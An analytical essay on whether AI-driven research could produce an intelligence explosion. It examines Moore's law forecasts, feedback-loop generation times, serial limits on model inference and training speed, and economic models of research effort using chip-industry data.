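Yudkowsky raised the question with the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts rely heavily on Moore's law. A chart of Kurzweil's showed a $1,000 computer becoming as powerful as one human brain, then a thousand brains, then a billion, on the same steady trend. Yudkowsky asked why the trend would keep its old pace once such minds existed. Kurzweil answered that superintelligent machines were what would keep it going. He also seemed to suggest that the difficulty of improving chips might grow as fast as the machines'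 ability to improve them. Yudkowsky dates this reply to 2001 and stresses that it was off the cuff.

To show why he finds the reply unconvincing, Yudkowsky imagines minds that run a million times as fast as ours. They would experience a year in 31 seconds, and the time from the birth of Socrates to the death of Alan Turing in about 21 hours. It would be strange if they still needed 18 calendar months to produce the next generation of chips.

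The disagreement depends on how much more research each doubling takes than the one before. If each takes *g* times as much, and the researchers double in speed each time, then every interval is *g*/2 times as long as the last:

| Research needed, compared with the previous doubling | Length of successive doublings (months) | Time to infinite speed |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 18, 9, 4.5, … | 36 months |
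| 1.5 times as much | 18, 13.5, 10.1, … | 72 months |
| Twice as much | 18, 18, 18, … | never |
| Three times as much | 18, 27, 40.5, … | never |

Kurzweil's suggestion corresponds to the third row, where growing difficulty exactly cancels growing speed. Yudkowsky thought it would be an odd coincidence if chips became so much harder to improve just as AIs took over the research. He also noted that Intel's investment had grown more slowly than the computing power of its chips. If he was right, each doubling had needed less than twice the effort of the last, as in the first two rows.

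More recent history is less favourable to him. Transistor density now takes about ten years to double, up from two, although the newest factories cost more than ever. If researchers' speed depended on density alone, the latest doubling would be hard enough to put chips in the last row or beyond. But AI chip performance still doubles quickly because designs have improved, so the answer depends on whether density or performance would determine the researchers' speed.

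### Extending the curve or explaining it

This exchange reflects a more general disagreement about forecasting. People who take the "outside view" predict an event from the record of similar events and ignore the details of the case. Psychologists have found that this often works better than reasoning from the details. For example, people who want to know when they will finish their Christmas shopping should ask when they finished last year. Imagining the shopping in detail makes their estimates more optimistic and less accurate.

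For chips, taking the outside view means extending the measured curve. We can count the transistors on a chip, but nobody has directly measured how "difficult" the next doubling is or how much "knowledge" it takes. Hanson argued that such concepts are far too easy to invent, and that people should show that a concept explains things we know well before using it to predict things we know little about.

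The opposing principle comes from the economist Robert Lucas. For years, low unemployment had gone with high inflation, a relationship called the Phillips curve. But economists had observed it while the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, was trying to moderate inflation. When the Fed accepted more inflation to bring unemployment down, employers and workers came to expect continued inflation, and the curve shifted. According to the Lucas critique, we can't assume that an observed pattern will survive a change in the conditions that produced it. To predict the effect of that change, we need a model of the underlying causes.

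Yudkowsky argues that Moore's law needn't hold for engineers who think faster than humans, because engineers thinking at human speed produced it. He also complains that people who take the outside view choose different comparisons and get different answers. Kurzweil compared the future with past progress in chips. Hanson compared it with the rise of farming and industry, and predicted an economy that doubles in a week to a month. Someone else compared it with past beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which came true.

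Yudkowsky's criticism is convincing but limited. We have no record of what happens when engineers speed up, so extending the old curve is a guess about a new situation. But we can't use the Lucas critique to predict the new curve. Yudkowsky concedes that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data, and that his own gave only vague, qualitative predictions. Since then, growth in density has slowed while the engineers were still human. Extending the curve or assuming that each doubling takes the same amount of research would therefore have failed even without AI.

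Yudkowsky was seventeen when he first asked what would happen to Moore's law if the researchers were computers. By 2013 he no longer expected Moore's law to matter much to an intelligence explosion. He thought better algorithms would bring larger gains, and an AI would spread to existing computers rather than wait for a factory to make new ones.

### How short each round must get

The equation d*y*/d*t* = e^*y* assumes that researchers speed up as soon as they have an idea, before anyone has made a chip. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), published by the research group Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord examines what happens when each improvement takes time to arrive. He gives the example of a microphone that picks up sound from its own loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps, one about every tenth of a second, because the sound has to cross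 the gap each time.

Ord calls the length of one full round of a feedback loop its generation time. He proves that capability reaches a vertical asymptote, meaning that it grows without limit before some finite date, if and only if two conditions hold:

1. The generation times add up to a finite total, however many rounds there are.
2. Capability eventually passes every finite level if the rounds continue forever.

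If the generation times add up to infinity, only a finite number of rounds fit in before any given date, and a finite number of finite improvements can't make capability infinite. If the times add up to a finite total, infinitely many rounds fit within that total, and by the second condition they carry capability past every level.

The original speed argument meets both conditions, since its rounds of 18, 9 and 4.5 months add up to 36 and speed doubles each time. But very large improvements can't make up for rounds that shorten too slowly, as two of Ord's examples show. Suppose that the first round takes a year:

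| | Fails the test | Passes the test |
|---|---|---|
| Length of round *n*, in years | 1/*n* | 1/*n*^1.01 |
| Effect of round *n* on capability *A* | multiplies it by 2^*A* | adds 1/*n* |
| Total length of all rounds | infinite | about 101 years |
| Vertical asymptote | no | yes |

These examples also show that the test is a poor guide to the near future. The failing case, which has no asymptote, grows far faster at first and would be much more dangerous to live through. If capability starts at 1, it reaches 2, 8 and 2,048 in the first three rounds. The fourth round ends after just over two years, with capability at a number 620 digits long. In the passing case, a million rounds take 13.5 years and add only about 14 points. Even one year before the asymptote, capability has risen by only about 460 points.

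The two sets of generation times are also nearly impossible to tell apart in practice. After a million rounds, the failing series has taken 14.4 years, only about a year more than the passing one. Ord therefore warns that measurements over a limited period cannot confirm or rule out growth towards an asymptote unless we already know the form of the equation.

His result does correct a common reading of smooth growth models. Economists often write d*A*/d*t* = *k* × *A*^*r*, where *k* and *r* are constants. When *r* is above 1, *A* grows faster than exponentially and always reaches infinity in a finite time. But if each round takes at least some fixed minimum time, faster-than-exponential growth never reaches infinity in a finite time, because only finitely many rounds fit into a finite period.

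Ord thinks a minimum is likely. Some feedback loops in AI take decades, such as replacing today's most advanced chip-printing technology, while others take seconds, such as an AI changing the software that surrounds it. The fastest loops improve only a small part of the system, so they would probably run out of improvements unless the slower parts changed too. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, also treat the time lag as a separate question for each loop.

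### The same researchers with a wait for their chips

Return to the researchers who double their speed after 18 months of work, and suppose that making the new chips always takes another six months:

| Round | Research (months) | Making chips (months) | Total time so far (months) | Speed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 6 | 24 | 2× |
| 2 | 9 | 6 | 39 | 4× |
| 3 | 4.5 | 6 | 49.5 | 8× |
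| 4 | 2.25 | 6 | 57.75 | 16× |
| 10 | 0.04 | 6 | 96 | 1,024× |

The rounds never get shorter than six months, so speed never becomes infinite. Instead, it settles into doubling every six months. The researchers become about 1,000 times as fast in eight years, whereas engineers who stayed at human speed would need 20 years for the same ten doublings. Ord expects a similar pattern, in which growth accelerates while machines take over the work, then settles at a faster exponential rate. Later it would level off as the technology approached its limits.

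Six months is optimistic, because TSMC needs five to seven years to bring a new process into mass production. With a five-year wait in every round, ten doublings would take 53 years, compared with 65 for human-speed engineers. Faster researchers hardly help if each round brings only one doubling, because most of the time is spent waiting.

But fast researchers could get much more than one doubling into each new generation of chips. Suppose that new chips arrive every six months and include everything the researchers have worked out since the last ones. At 18 months of research per doubling, researchers who are *s* times as fast as humans improve the next chips by a factor of 2^(*s*/3):

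| Months | 0 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 | 30 | 36 | 42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 1 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 4.4 | 12 | 210 | 2 × 10²³ |

Little seems to happen for two years, and then speed passes any plausible physical limit during the fourth year. Speed still has no asymptote, because the generation time is fixed.

The last figure can't be right, though. Between months 36 and 42 the researchers experience about 105 years, and the formula gives 70 doublings for that period, even though they never make or test any of the chips in between. Engineers need to see how one process performs before they design the next, which limits how much speed they can gain in a single round. If that limit were a hundredfold gain every five years, speed would grow about 2.5-fold a year, compared with 1.4-fold if it doubled every two years.

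## How fast do AI systems think, and do newer chips make them faster?

At standard prices, leading AI models write about 50 to 70 tokens a second for each user, hardly more than in early 2024. Some premium services now run at 750 or more. Newer chips of the same type probably raise the top speed for one user by less than 10% a year, which is about how slowly single processors now improve. Most of the recent jump came from keeping the model in faster memory and from software that lets the model produce several tokens in one step.

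### Why clock speed is the wrong measure

Ege Erdil's *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (2024) explains that a GPU can do almost nothing useful in one clock cycle. On Nvidia's A100, reading a number from even the nearest cache takes about 30 cycles. The smallest matrix multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 cycles, and one large enough to use the chip efficiently takes about 100 microseconds. So although a GPU's clock pulses about a billion times a second and synapses in the brain typically fire 1 to 100 times a second, it doesn't follow that an AI thinks millions of times as fast as a person.

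A language model needs many of these multiplications in a row. Each token has to pass through the model's layers in order, because every layer works on the output of the one before. The model can't normally start on the next token until it has finished the last, because its own earlier words are part of its input. With 100 layers and two multiplications in each, that gives

200 × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds per token, or 50 tokens per second

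The GPU can work on many users' texts during those 20 milliseconds. This raises throughput, but no user gets an answer sooner.

### Reading the model for every token

A more careful estimate starts from memory. To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's weights (its parameters), and a GPU's caches are far too small to hold them all. For one user on one chip, therefore,

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

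Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs can read about 8 terabytes per second. Models good enough to automate programming have trillions of parameters, according to *How to serve trillions of tokens for trillion-parameter coding agents* (Cai, Frye and colleagues, 2026). If a model has one trillion parameters, stored in one byte each, one GPU would take an eighth of a second to read them for each token, so the limit is 8 tokens per second. This ignores the fact that the parameters would not fit on one GPU.

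Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 8 doubles the limit to 16. If the model is also a mixture of experts that uses only a twentieth of its weights for each token, it reads 25 gigabytes per token instead of 500, which raises the limit to 320. The phone maker Xiaomi combined both methods in a trillion-parameter model, but converted only the experts to 4 bits because converting everything made the model worse at reasoning and programming (*MiMo-V2.5-Pro-UltraSpeed*, 2026).

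### Why more chips eventually slow a model down

If eight chips each hold an eighth of every layer, they can read the weights in an eighth of the time. But they have to combine their results after each multiplication, and every exchange takes time. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives a simple formula for *N* chips:

time per token = bytes read ÷ (*N* × bandwidth) + layers × 4 × 2 microseconds × (√*N* − 1)

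The 4 is the number of multiplications in each layer that must happen in sequence. The square root appears because, in the best arrangement, each exchange involves only about √*N* of the chips. The table applies the formula to Meta's Llama 3 70B running on Nvidia's H100 chips. The model has 80 layers and 70 billion weights of two bytes each.

| Chips | Reading weights (ms) | Exchanging results (ms) | Tokens per second |
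|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.4 | 0 | 24 |
| 8 | 5.3 | 1.2 | 155 |
| 26 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 235 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 5.8 | 162 |

Beyond 26 chips, adding more makes the model slower, however much the owner is willing to spend.

At the best number of chips, doubling the memory bandwidth raises the top speed by about 26%, while halving the delay in each exchange raises it by about 59%. This helps explain why newer chips have increased the speed for a single user so little. In a fuller version of the model, which adds the time needed to start each operation, Erdil estimates a top speed for Llama 3 70B of 105 tokens per second on the V100 of 2017, 132 on the A100 of 2020 and 152 on the H100 of 2022. The estimated top speed therefore rose by 45% in five years, or less than 8% a year, whereas chips' price-performance has grown by 30–49% a year.

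Delay matters even more for the trillion-parameter model. Eight Blackwell chips could read its 25 gigabytes in 0.4 milliseconds. With 70 layers, the chips would exchange results 280 times per token. If each exchange took about 13 microseconds, which is Erdil's figure for eight H100s, the exchanges would take 3.6 milliseconds in total. The model would run at about 250 tokens per second, compared with 2,560 if reading memory were the only limit.

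### Faster memory and educated guesses

One way around the memory limit is to keep the weights on the chip. Cerebras makes processors the size of a whole wafer, each with 44 gigabytes of SRAM. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026) describes how the weights stay in place while tokens pass from one wafer to the next. The drawback is that this takes a lot of silicon. A 500-gigabyte model would fill 12 wafers, and SRAM cells have almost stopped shrinking.

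Another method, speculative decoding, gets several tokens from each reading of the weights:

1. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, for example five.
2. The large model processes all five together and works out how likely it would have been to write each one. This takes little longer than producing a single token, because the chips read the weights only once.
3. The program goes through the draft in order and keeps or rejects each token at random. The chance of rejection is higher if the large model was much less likely than the small one to choose that token.
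4. At the first rejection, the large model supplies its own token, and the small model starts a new draft from there.

The rule for rejecting tokens ensures that every possible text is exactly as likely as if the large model had written it alone. If each token has an 80% chance of acceptance, a draft of five yields on average

(1 − 0.8⁵) ÷ (1 − 0.8) ≈ 3.4 tokens

Longer drafts in speculative decoding bring diminishing returns, since even an endless draft would yield only five tokens. Erdil estimates that speculative decoding makes Llama 3.1 405B about twice as fast at a similar cost.

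The small model normally drafts one token at a time, which is also serial. Xiaomi instead uses a draft model that fills in a whole block of tokens at once. Xiaomi combined this with 4-bit weights and custom software to generate more than 1,000 tokens per second on eight ordinary GPUs.

### One fast user or many slow ones

A chip can use each weight it reads for many users' texts before reading the next one. An H100 can do about 1,000 trillion operations per second but read only 3.3 trillion bytes. In the time it takes to read one two-byte weight, it can do about 600 operations. Each user's token needs two operations per weight, so the chip can serve about 300 users in nearly the same time as one. Serving one user at a time leaves almost all of the chip's arithmetic capacity unused.

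When a model runs across many chips, serving more users slows the output each one gets, because the chips have more results to exchange. A provider can therefore serve a few customers quickly, or produce more tokens in total by serving many customers more slowly. Erdil found that the speeds providers chose in 2024 made sense if customers valued a token about eight times as much when it came twice as fast.

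The price of extra speed has fallen quickly. In February 2026, Anthropic charged six times the normal price to run Claude Opus 4.6 at 2.5 times the speed (Willison, 2026). Anthropic's *Fast mode* still offers up to 2.5 times the standard speed, but on Claude Fable 5.2 it now costs $80 per million output tokens, twice the standard price of $40 (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2*). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also lists fast mode at twice the standard price, and Xiaomi's service cost three times as much for about ten times the speed.

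### Speeds since 2023

GPT-4, released in 2023, could have reached at most 56 tokens per second on H100s without speculative decoding, according to Erdil's simple formula and an unofficial description of the model's design. For 2026, Build Fast with AI gives a standard speed for Claude Opus 4.7, and Ganglani's *Mercury 2.5 770 tok/s Benchmark* (2026) gives one for Mercury 2.5, which drafts and refines many tokens at once. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a service on Cerebras hardware that runs GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens per second, 14 times its standard speed. The figures marked "about" for GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 are 750 divided by the ratios that OpenAI and Er report.

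| Date | Model and service | Tokens per second for one user | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Typical large model | about 50 | Erdil's 2024 post |
| 2024 | Llama 3 70B, fastest provider using Nvidia chips | about 150 | Erdil |
| 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7, standard | 61 | Build Fast with AI |
| June 2026 | Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro, UltraSpeed | over 1,000 | Xiaomi |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | about 54 | OpenAI |
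| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5, standard | about 68 | Er |
| August 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, fast mode | about 150 | Er |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 | OpenAI |
| September 2026 | Mercury 2.5 | about 780 | Ganglani |

Standard speeds rose by at most a third in two and a half years, while growth of 49% a year would have multiplied the chips' price-performance by 2.7. Developers mostly used better hardware and methods to offer larger models and lower prices.

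The fastest services improved much more than price-performance did. At 750 tokens per second, they run at 15 times the typical speed of early 2024. But moving the weights into on-chip memory is a one-time gain, and how often the guesses are right limits the speedup from drafting.

Better software may still make AI systems much faster without new chips. Harris (2026), in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, reports that OpenAI's newest fast service runs GPT-6 Astra at up to eight times its standard speed on ordinary Blackwell GPUs. OpenAI used its internal models to help tune the software.

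### How long an answer takes

Many current models reason at length before they answer, so a user may wait longer than before even if each token comes faster. At 60 tokens per second, an answer of 500 tokens takes about eight seconds. If the model first writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning, the total time is nearly six minutes. Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* therefore includes reasoning time in the wait for the first token of an answer.

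Newer models can also reach the same result with less reasoning. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million tokens on a set of university-level maths problems and got about 27% right. In December, GPT-5.2 on a low reasoning setting got the same score with 5 million, according to gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI's data. At equal speed per token, that would make the work more than eight times faster in eight months. No recent generation of chips has come close to that speedup. APIYI, which resells access to AI models, repeats OpenAI's figure that GPT-6 Astra needs about 70% fewer tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol for equivalent tasks. Users can use these savings to get answers sooner or to tackle harder problems.

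Writing tokens is also only part of the work. In Cerebras's own test on office tasks, the Ultrafast version of GPT-5.6 Sol finished 5.6 times as fast as the standard version, although it can write up to 14 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, that would happen if about 12% of the original time went on other things, such as running programs. In that case, faster writing alone could make these tasks at most about nine times as fast.

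### Comparing models with people

People read about four words a second, and Erdil estimates that a fast typist writes about one. By his conversion of 50 tokens to roughly 20 words, a model at 60 tokens per second writes 24 words a second, six times as fast as people read. At 750 tokens per second, it writes 300 times as fast as a fast typist.

These ratios are a poor measure of thinking speed, because much human thought never becomes words, while a reasoning model may write thousands of words to reach a conclusion that an expert sees at once. Speed also has to be compared at equal quality. Erdil's example is chess in 1997, when a program on an ordinary computer could match the best players only if it had far more time than they did.

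Another approach is to compare computing power. By one estimate, the brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, similar to a single H100. That much computing power could run the language models of early 2024 at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second, so Erdil concluded that AI did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense. The fastest services have since approached or reached the bottom of that range. But the estimate for the brain is very rough, and for most purposes it is more useful to compare how long a model and a person take to do the same job equally well.

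Current speeds are far from any physical limit. In *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, Gwern suggests that a programming task that takes 1.5 seconds on Cerebras hardware could take 10 milliseconds. This would require building the weights into the circuits, merging layers, and running several small models at once and picking the best result. Gwern presents this as a guess. Smaller models with fewer layers also usually give worse answers.

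A chip engineer who replied to Erdil's post argued that a machine with a separate multiplier for every weight could think about a million times as fast as a brain. To run a model with 175 billion weights, the machine would need as much silicon as 310,000 H100s. Erdil objected that signals take time to cross so much silicon, and that each layer would still have to wait for the one before. The engineer expected nobody to build such a machine, because slower hardware shared by many users provides more value for the same money.

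### How quickly a model can learn

Training also has serial limits. In each step, the chips run the model on a batch of examples, work out how each weight should change to reduce the errors, and update the weights. Each update starts from the weights that the last one produced, so the updates have to happen one after another.

Developers can divide a batch among thousands of chips, but larger batches help only up to a point. A small batch gives a noisy estimate of how the weights should change. Once the batch is large enough to give a clear estimate, further examples mostly confirm it. A common approximation is

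updates needed = minimum × (1 + critical batch size ÷ batch size)

At the critical batch size, training takes twice the minimum number of updates. A batch ten times as large cuts this to 1.1 times the minimum, or 45% fewer updates, but the developer has to process 5.5 times as many examples.

Communication delay limits how many training updates can run in a day. Suppose developers split each copy of a 100-layer model over 128 H100s. By Erdil's figures, starting a multiplication and combining the results then takes about 33 microseconds. An update needs about 800 of these steps in order, half to process the examples and half to work backwards from the errors. That takes 26 milliseconds, which allows at most about 3.3 million updates a day. A run of a million updates would take at least seven hours, even with unlimited chips and instant arithmetic. This would set a minimum time per round for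 any self-improvement loop that trains a new model from scratch in each round.

Large training runs are not yet close to this limit. If a million updates take 100 days, each update takes 8.6 seconds, more than 300 times the minimum. For now, total computing power therefore matters far more than delay.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task, can be much more serial. An attempt of 100,000 tokens takes 28 minutes at 60 tokens per second. If every update has to wait for new attempts, the model can be updated only about 50 times a day, and 1,000 updates take 19 days. At 750 tokens per second, they would take a day and a half. Developers can avoid some of the waiting by training on attempts from a slightly older version of the model, but attempts that are too old contain mistakes the model no longer makes.

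## Do more AI researchers make up for not having faster ones?

More AI researchers can make up for slower ones, but it may take many more. If crowding makes each extra researcher less useful, matching a 100-fold gain in speed could take from a few hundred to 10,000 times as many researchers. In the past, however, chips improved much faster than they became harder to improve. If that pattern held and the number of AI researchers grew as fast as chips improved, progress would accelerate even if none of them thought any faster. But the data end in 2014, before growth in transistor density slowed, and come from a period when laboratories and factories grew along with the number of researchers.

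### Ten thousand people for a year

In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky claims that ten thousand researchers can't do in one year what a hundred can do in a hundred years, although both groups put in 10,000 years of work. In a later report, he explains that discoveries build on one another, so nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine.

 

Yudkowsky notes that Intel spent about 17% of its sales on research, so it could have afforded to hire twice as many researchers to bring out new chips twice as fast, but it didn't. He infers that Intel expected most of its future gains to come from discoveries that had to wait for current ones. Carl Shulman, who commented on a draft, suggested that Intel might also have been waiting for discoveries made elsewhere.

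In another example, Garry Kasparov played a chess game in 1999 against a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on their moves over the internet. The team played far better than its best members could have played alone, but Kasparov won after four months. He was reading the team's online discussions, though, which weakens the evidence.

Yudkowsky also thinks that science progressed about as much between 1930 and 1970 as between 1970 and 2010, despite the vast increase in the number of scientists, though he admits that he is judging most fields from a distance. He mainly blames human institutions, which weakens the case against large numbers of AIs. People spend years learning what others already know and can share ideas only through speech and writing, whereas an AI could pass on a skill by copying it. But copies of one AI might all have the same ideas, which would make duplication worse.

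### Workers that money can buy

Robin Hanson put more weight on the number of workers. Companies can spend their profits on more machines, but they can't manufacture skilled workers. In a 1998 model that Yudkowsky summarises, Hanson supposed that computers could run copies of scanned human brains. Companies could then add workers by buying computers, and the world economy would double within months.

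Suppose a computer running one skilled AI worker earns enough in three months, after running costs, to pay for another. If the owners reinvest everything, the workforce doubles every three months, although no worker is faster or cleverer than a person. Growth would slow if the new workers drove down pay, or if factories couldn't make computers fast enough.

Hanson also expected large groups to innovate better than small ones. His example in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) is Douglas Engelbart, whose team built computer tools in the 1960s to help it build better tools. The team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but it never became radically more productive, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concludes that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders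 and users.

Yudkowsky accepted that cheaper computing would allow more simulated researchers. But he expected somebody to try to make them more intelligent, and he thought this would matter more.

### An equation for research

Economists can express the dispute with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives it as

d*A*/d*t* = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1−β)

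- *A* is the level of technology, such as the performance of a chip, and d*A*/d*t* is how fast it rises.
- *L* is the number of researchers.
- δ (delta) is a constant that reflects how productive each researcher is.
- λ (lambda), the duplication exponent, describes how output grows with the number of researchers. If λ is 1, twice as many produce twice as much. If it is 0.5, it takes four times as many to produce twice as much, because they duplicate work or get in each other's way.
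- β (beta), the difficulty exponent, describes how much harder progress becomes. If β is 0, a fixed number of researchers can keep technology growing by the same percentage every year. If it is above 0, the percentage falls as technology advances.

Yudkowsky's claim about the two groups means that λ is below 1. If λ is 0.5 and we ignore rising difficulty, a hundred people working for a hundred years produce 100 × √100 = 1,000 units of progress, while ten thousand people working for one year produce √10,000 = 100 units. If λ is 1, the groups produce the same amount.

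Faster researchers avoid this loss. If everything they need speeds up with them, researchers who are 100 times as fast get through 100 years of work in a year:

| λ | Progress with 100 times the speed | Progress with 100 times the researchers | Researchers needed to match 100 times the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100× | 100× | 100× |
| 0.75 | 100× | 32× | 464× |
| 0.5 | 100× | 10× | 10,000× |

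The stall in serial speed therefore matters a lot if λ is 0.5 and not at all if λ is 1. Thinking faster helps less, though, when researchers have to wait for experiments. If a tenth of a project's time goes on experiments that nobody can speed up, researchers who think 100 times as fast finish the project only about nine times as fast.

### How much do researchers get in each other's way?

The value of λ is uncertain. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) use 1, check their results with 0.75, and report that economists have reached no consensus. One economist they cite considers values above 1, because researchers can also help each other.

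In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) choose 0.75 as a conservative value for λ. They cite work by Jones and Williams that suggests λ is above 0.5, and a paper by Ekerdt and Wu (2024) that suggests a higher figure for AI. Ekerdt and Wu argue that about half of the apparent crowding arises because the ablest people tend to become researchers first, so average ability falls as a field grows. Copies of an AI would all be equally able, so this effect would not apply to them.

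This evidence comes from human research, which has mostly grown gradually. Bloom and colleagues point out that doubling research within a single year could cause more duplication than doubling it over a long period. The number of AI researchers could grow much faster than human research has, so the historical value of λ may be too high for them, even if their equal ability raises λ.

With enough AI researchers, the exact value of λ could matter less. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that making technological progress ten times as fast for a decade would take about 620 times today's research effort by the end. Effort would have to jump 21.5-fold at the start and then grow by 40% a year to keep up with rising difficulty. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after it matches human effort. Even if λ were 0.5, this growth would multiply research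 output by about 3,000, before accounting for problems getting harder. But the scenario assumes ten years of rapid improvement in algorithms and rapid growth in computing supply.

### Eighteen times the effort for the same doubling

Chips provide some of the best evidence on rising difficulty. Bloom and colleagues added up research spending by 30 chip makers and 11 makers of chipmaking equipment, counting only part of the spending of companies that also had other lines of business. They divided the total by the wages of highly educated workers to estimate how many researchers it could have paid for.

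By this measure, research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or about 7% a year. The team assumed that transistor density kept doubling every two years, or growing about 35% a year with continuous compounding. If researchers had stayed as productive as in 1971, density would have been growing 18 times as fast by 2014. Instead, each researcher's contribution to the growth rate fell by 6.8% a year.

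These figures give the ratio of β to λ. Dividing Jones's equation by *A* gives the growth rate:

growth rate of *A* = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(−β)

For this to stay constant, the gain from extra researchers has to cancel the rise in difficulty:

λ × growth rate of *L* = β × growth rate of *A*

Therefore β/λ = 6.8 ÷ 35, or about 0.2. After each doubling of density, the industry needed about 15% more researchers (2^0.2 ≈ 1.15) to double it again on schedule.

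Now suppose that AIs do all the research and that their number grows in proportion to chip performance. Each doubling then brings 100% more researchers, when 15% more would be enough to keep the old pace. Replacing *L* in Jones's equation with a multiple of *A* gives

d*A*/d*t* = constant × *A*^(1+λ−β)

Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if β/λ is below 1. A ratio of 0.2 easily meets this condition. The exact value of λ affects how quickly growth accelerates, but not whether it does.

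The table compares this with a case in which better chips make a fixed number of researchers faster. It starts with a doubling that takes 24 months and updates the pace after each one:

| λ | Doublings with more researchers (months) | Total of all doublings | Doublings with faster researchers (months) | Total of all doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24, 13.8, 7.9, … | 56 months | 24, 13.8, 7.9, … | 56 months |
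| 0.75 | 24, 15.8, 10.4, … | 71 months | 24, 13.3, 7.4, … | 54 months |
| 0.5 | 24, 18.2, 13.8, … | 99 months | 24, 12.9, 6.9, … | 52 months |

With λ at 0.5, relying on more AI researchers instead of faster ones nearly doubles the total time, but the intervals still shrink. The totals can't be literal forecasts, because making a new generation of chips always takes some time.

The ratio stays below 1 for every measure of research spending that Bloom and colleagues use. Their narrowest industry-wide measure rises 8-fold, for a ratio of about 0.14, and their broadest rises 26-fold, for a ratio of 0.22. Counting only Intel's relevant research gives a 347-fold rise and a ratio of 0.39, but Intel was tiny in 1971.

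### The same evidence used against an explosion

Thorstad cites the 18-fold figure as a reason to doubt that AI will improve explosively. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. In agriculture, similarly, research spending in developed countries rose by more than 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. He argues that using AIs as researchers wouldn't help, because the difficulty comes from the problems themselves. Even a slow decline in productivity becomes large over many rounds of improvement.

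He is right about the decline, but the number of researchers would compound too. Over ten doublings of chip performance, a ratio of 0.2 means that keeping the old pace takes four times as many researchers. If AI researchers multiplied in line with performance, there would be 1,024 times as many. Better chips didn't create more people, so progress with human researchers didn't accelerate in this way.

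Thorstad's objection is stronger outside the chip industry. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that, across the economy, increasing the number of researchers by 4% a year raises the level of technology by 1.25% a year. At that ratio of 3.2 to 1, technological progress would slow even if the number of researchers rose in proportion to the level of technology. Chips are unusual in how much they have improved for each increase in research effort.

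Thorstad also objects that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware. The number of transistors on leading chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times as intelligent. This is a serious problem for the assumption that better chips produce proportionally cleverer machines. The argument from numbers doesn't depend on that assumption, since twice the computing power can run twice as many researchers of the same ability.

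But the argument then supports a more modest conclusion. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls this kind of growth a "labour explosion", in which the amount of research grows but the researchers needn't become more intelligent. Thorstad distinguishes the claim he rejects, about machines far more intelligent than people, from weaker economic claims that he considers contentious but worth taking seriously. Hanson's economy of copied minds is closer to the weaker claims.

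### Researchers without laboratories

The objection about bottlenecks is harder to answer. Thorstad points out that better hardware requires mines, factories, specialised equipment and large amounts of energy, and that one slow step can delay the whole process.

This problem is easy to overlook because Bloom and colleagues counted researchers by dividing all research spending, including spending on equipment and materials, by wages. Their ratio of 0.2 therefore describes what happened when researchers and laboratories both grew, but an AI company could multiply its researchers without multiplying its laboratories.

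To see how much this matters, suppose that research effort depends on both researchers and equipment (*K*):

effort = *L*^*a* × *K*^(1−*a*)

Here *a* is the weight of thinking in research. If the equipment stays fixed, extra researchers raise output by a factor of *L*^(*a*λ), so growth accelerates only if *a* is larger than β/λ, or about 0.2. With λ at 0.75 and *a* at 0.5, successive doublings would take 24, 20.5 and 17.6 months. With *a* at 0.1, they would take 24, 25.3 and 26.6 months, so progress would slow down.

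Even this formula may overstate how much extra researchers help, because under it, more thinking can make up for any shortage of equipment. If every test needs a machine and all the machines are busy, more researchers may only lengthen the queue. The same problem can arise in AI research. Most of the researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run.

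MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that experiments and equipment would slow progress, but they expect a century's worth of technology in less than ten years. One of their reasons is that overall progress depends on the average across many areas. This is reasonable for technology in general but less helpful for chips, because a new chip needs a design, a manufacturing process and a working factory. Rapid progress on the design can't replace a missing factory.

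Chip factories also limit the number of AI researchers. That number rises in step with chip performance only if owners keep replacing old chips with a similar number of new ones. Bajarin estimates that the cost of factory capacity has nearly doubled since TSMC's N5 process, so a fixed budget would buy less capacity. Extra investment could make up the difference, as in Hanson's model, but only if AI workers earned enough to pay for it.

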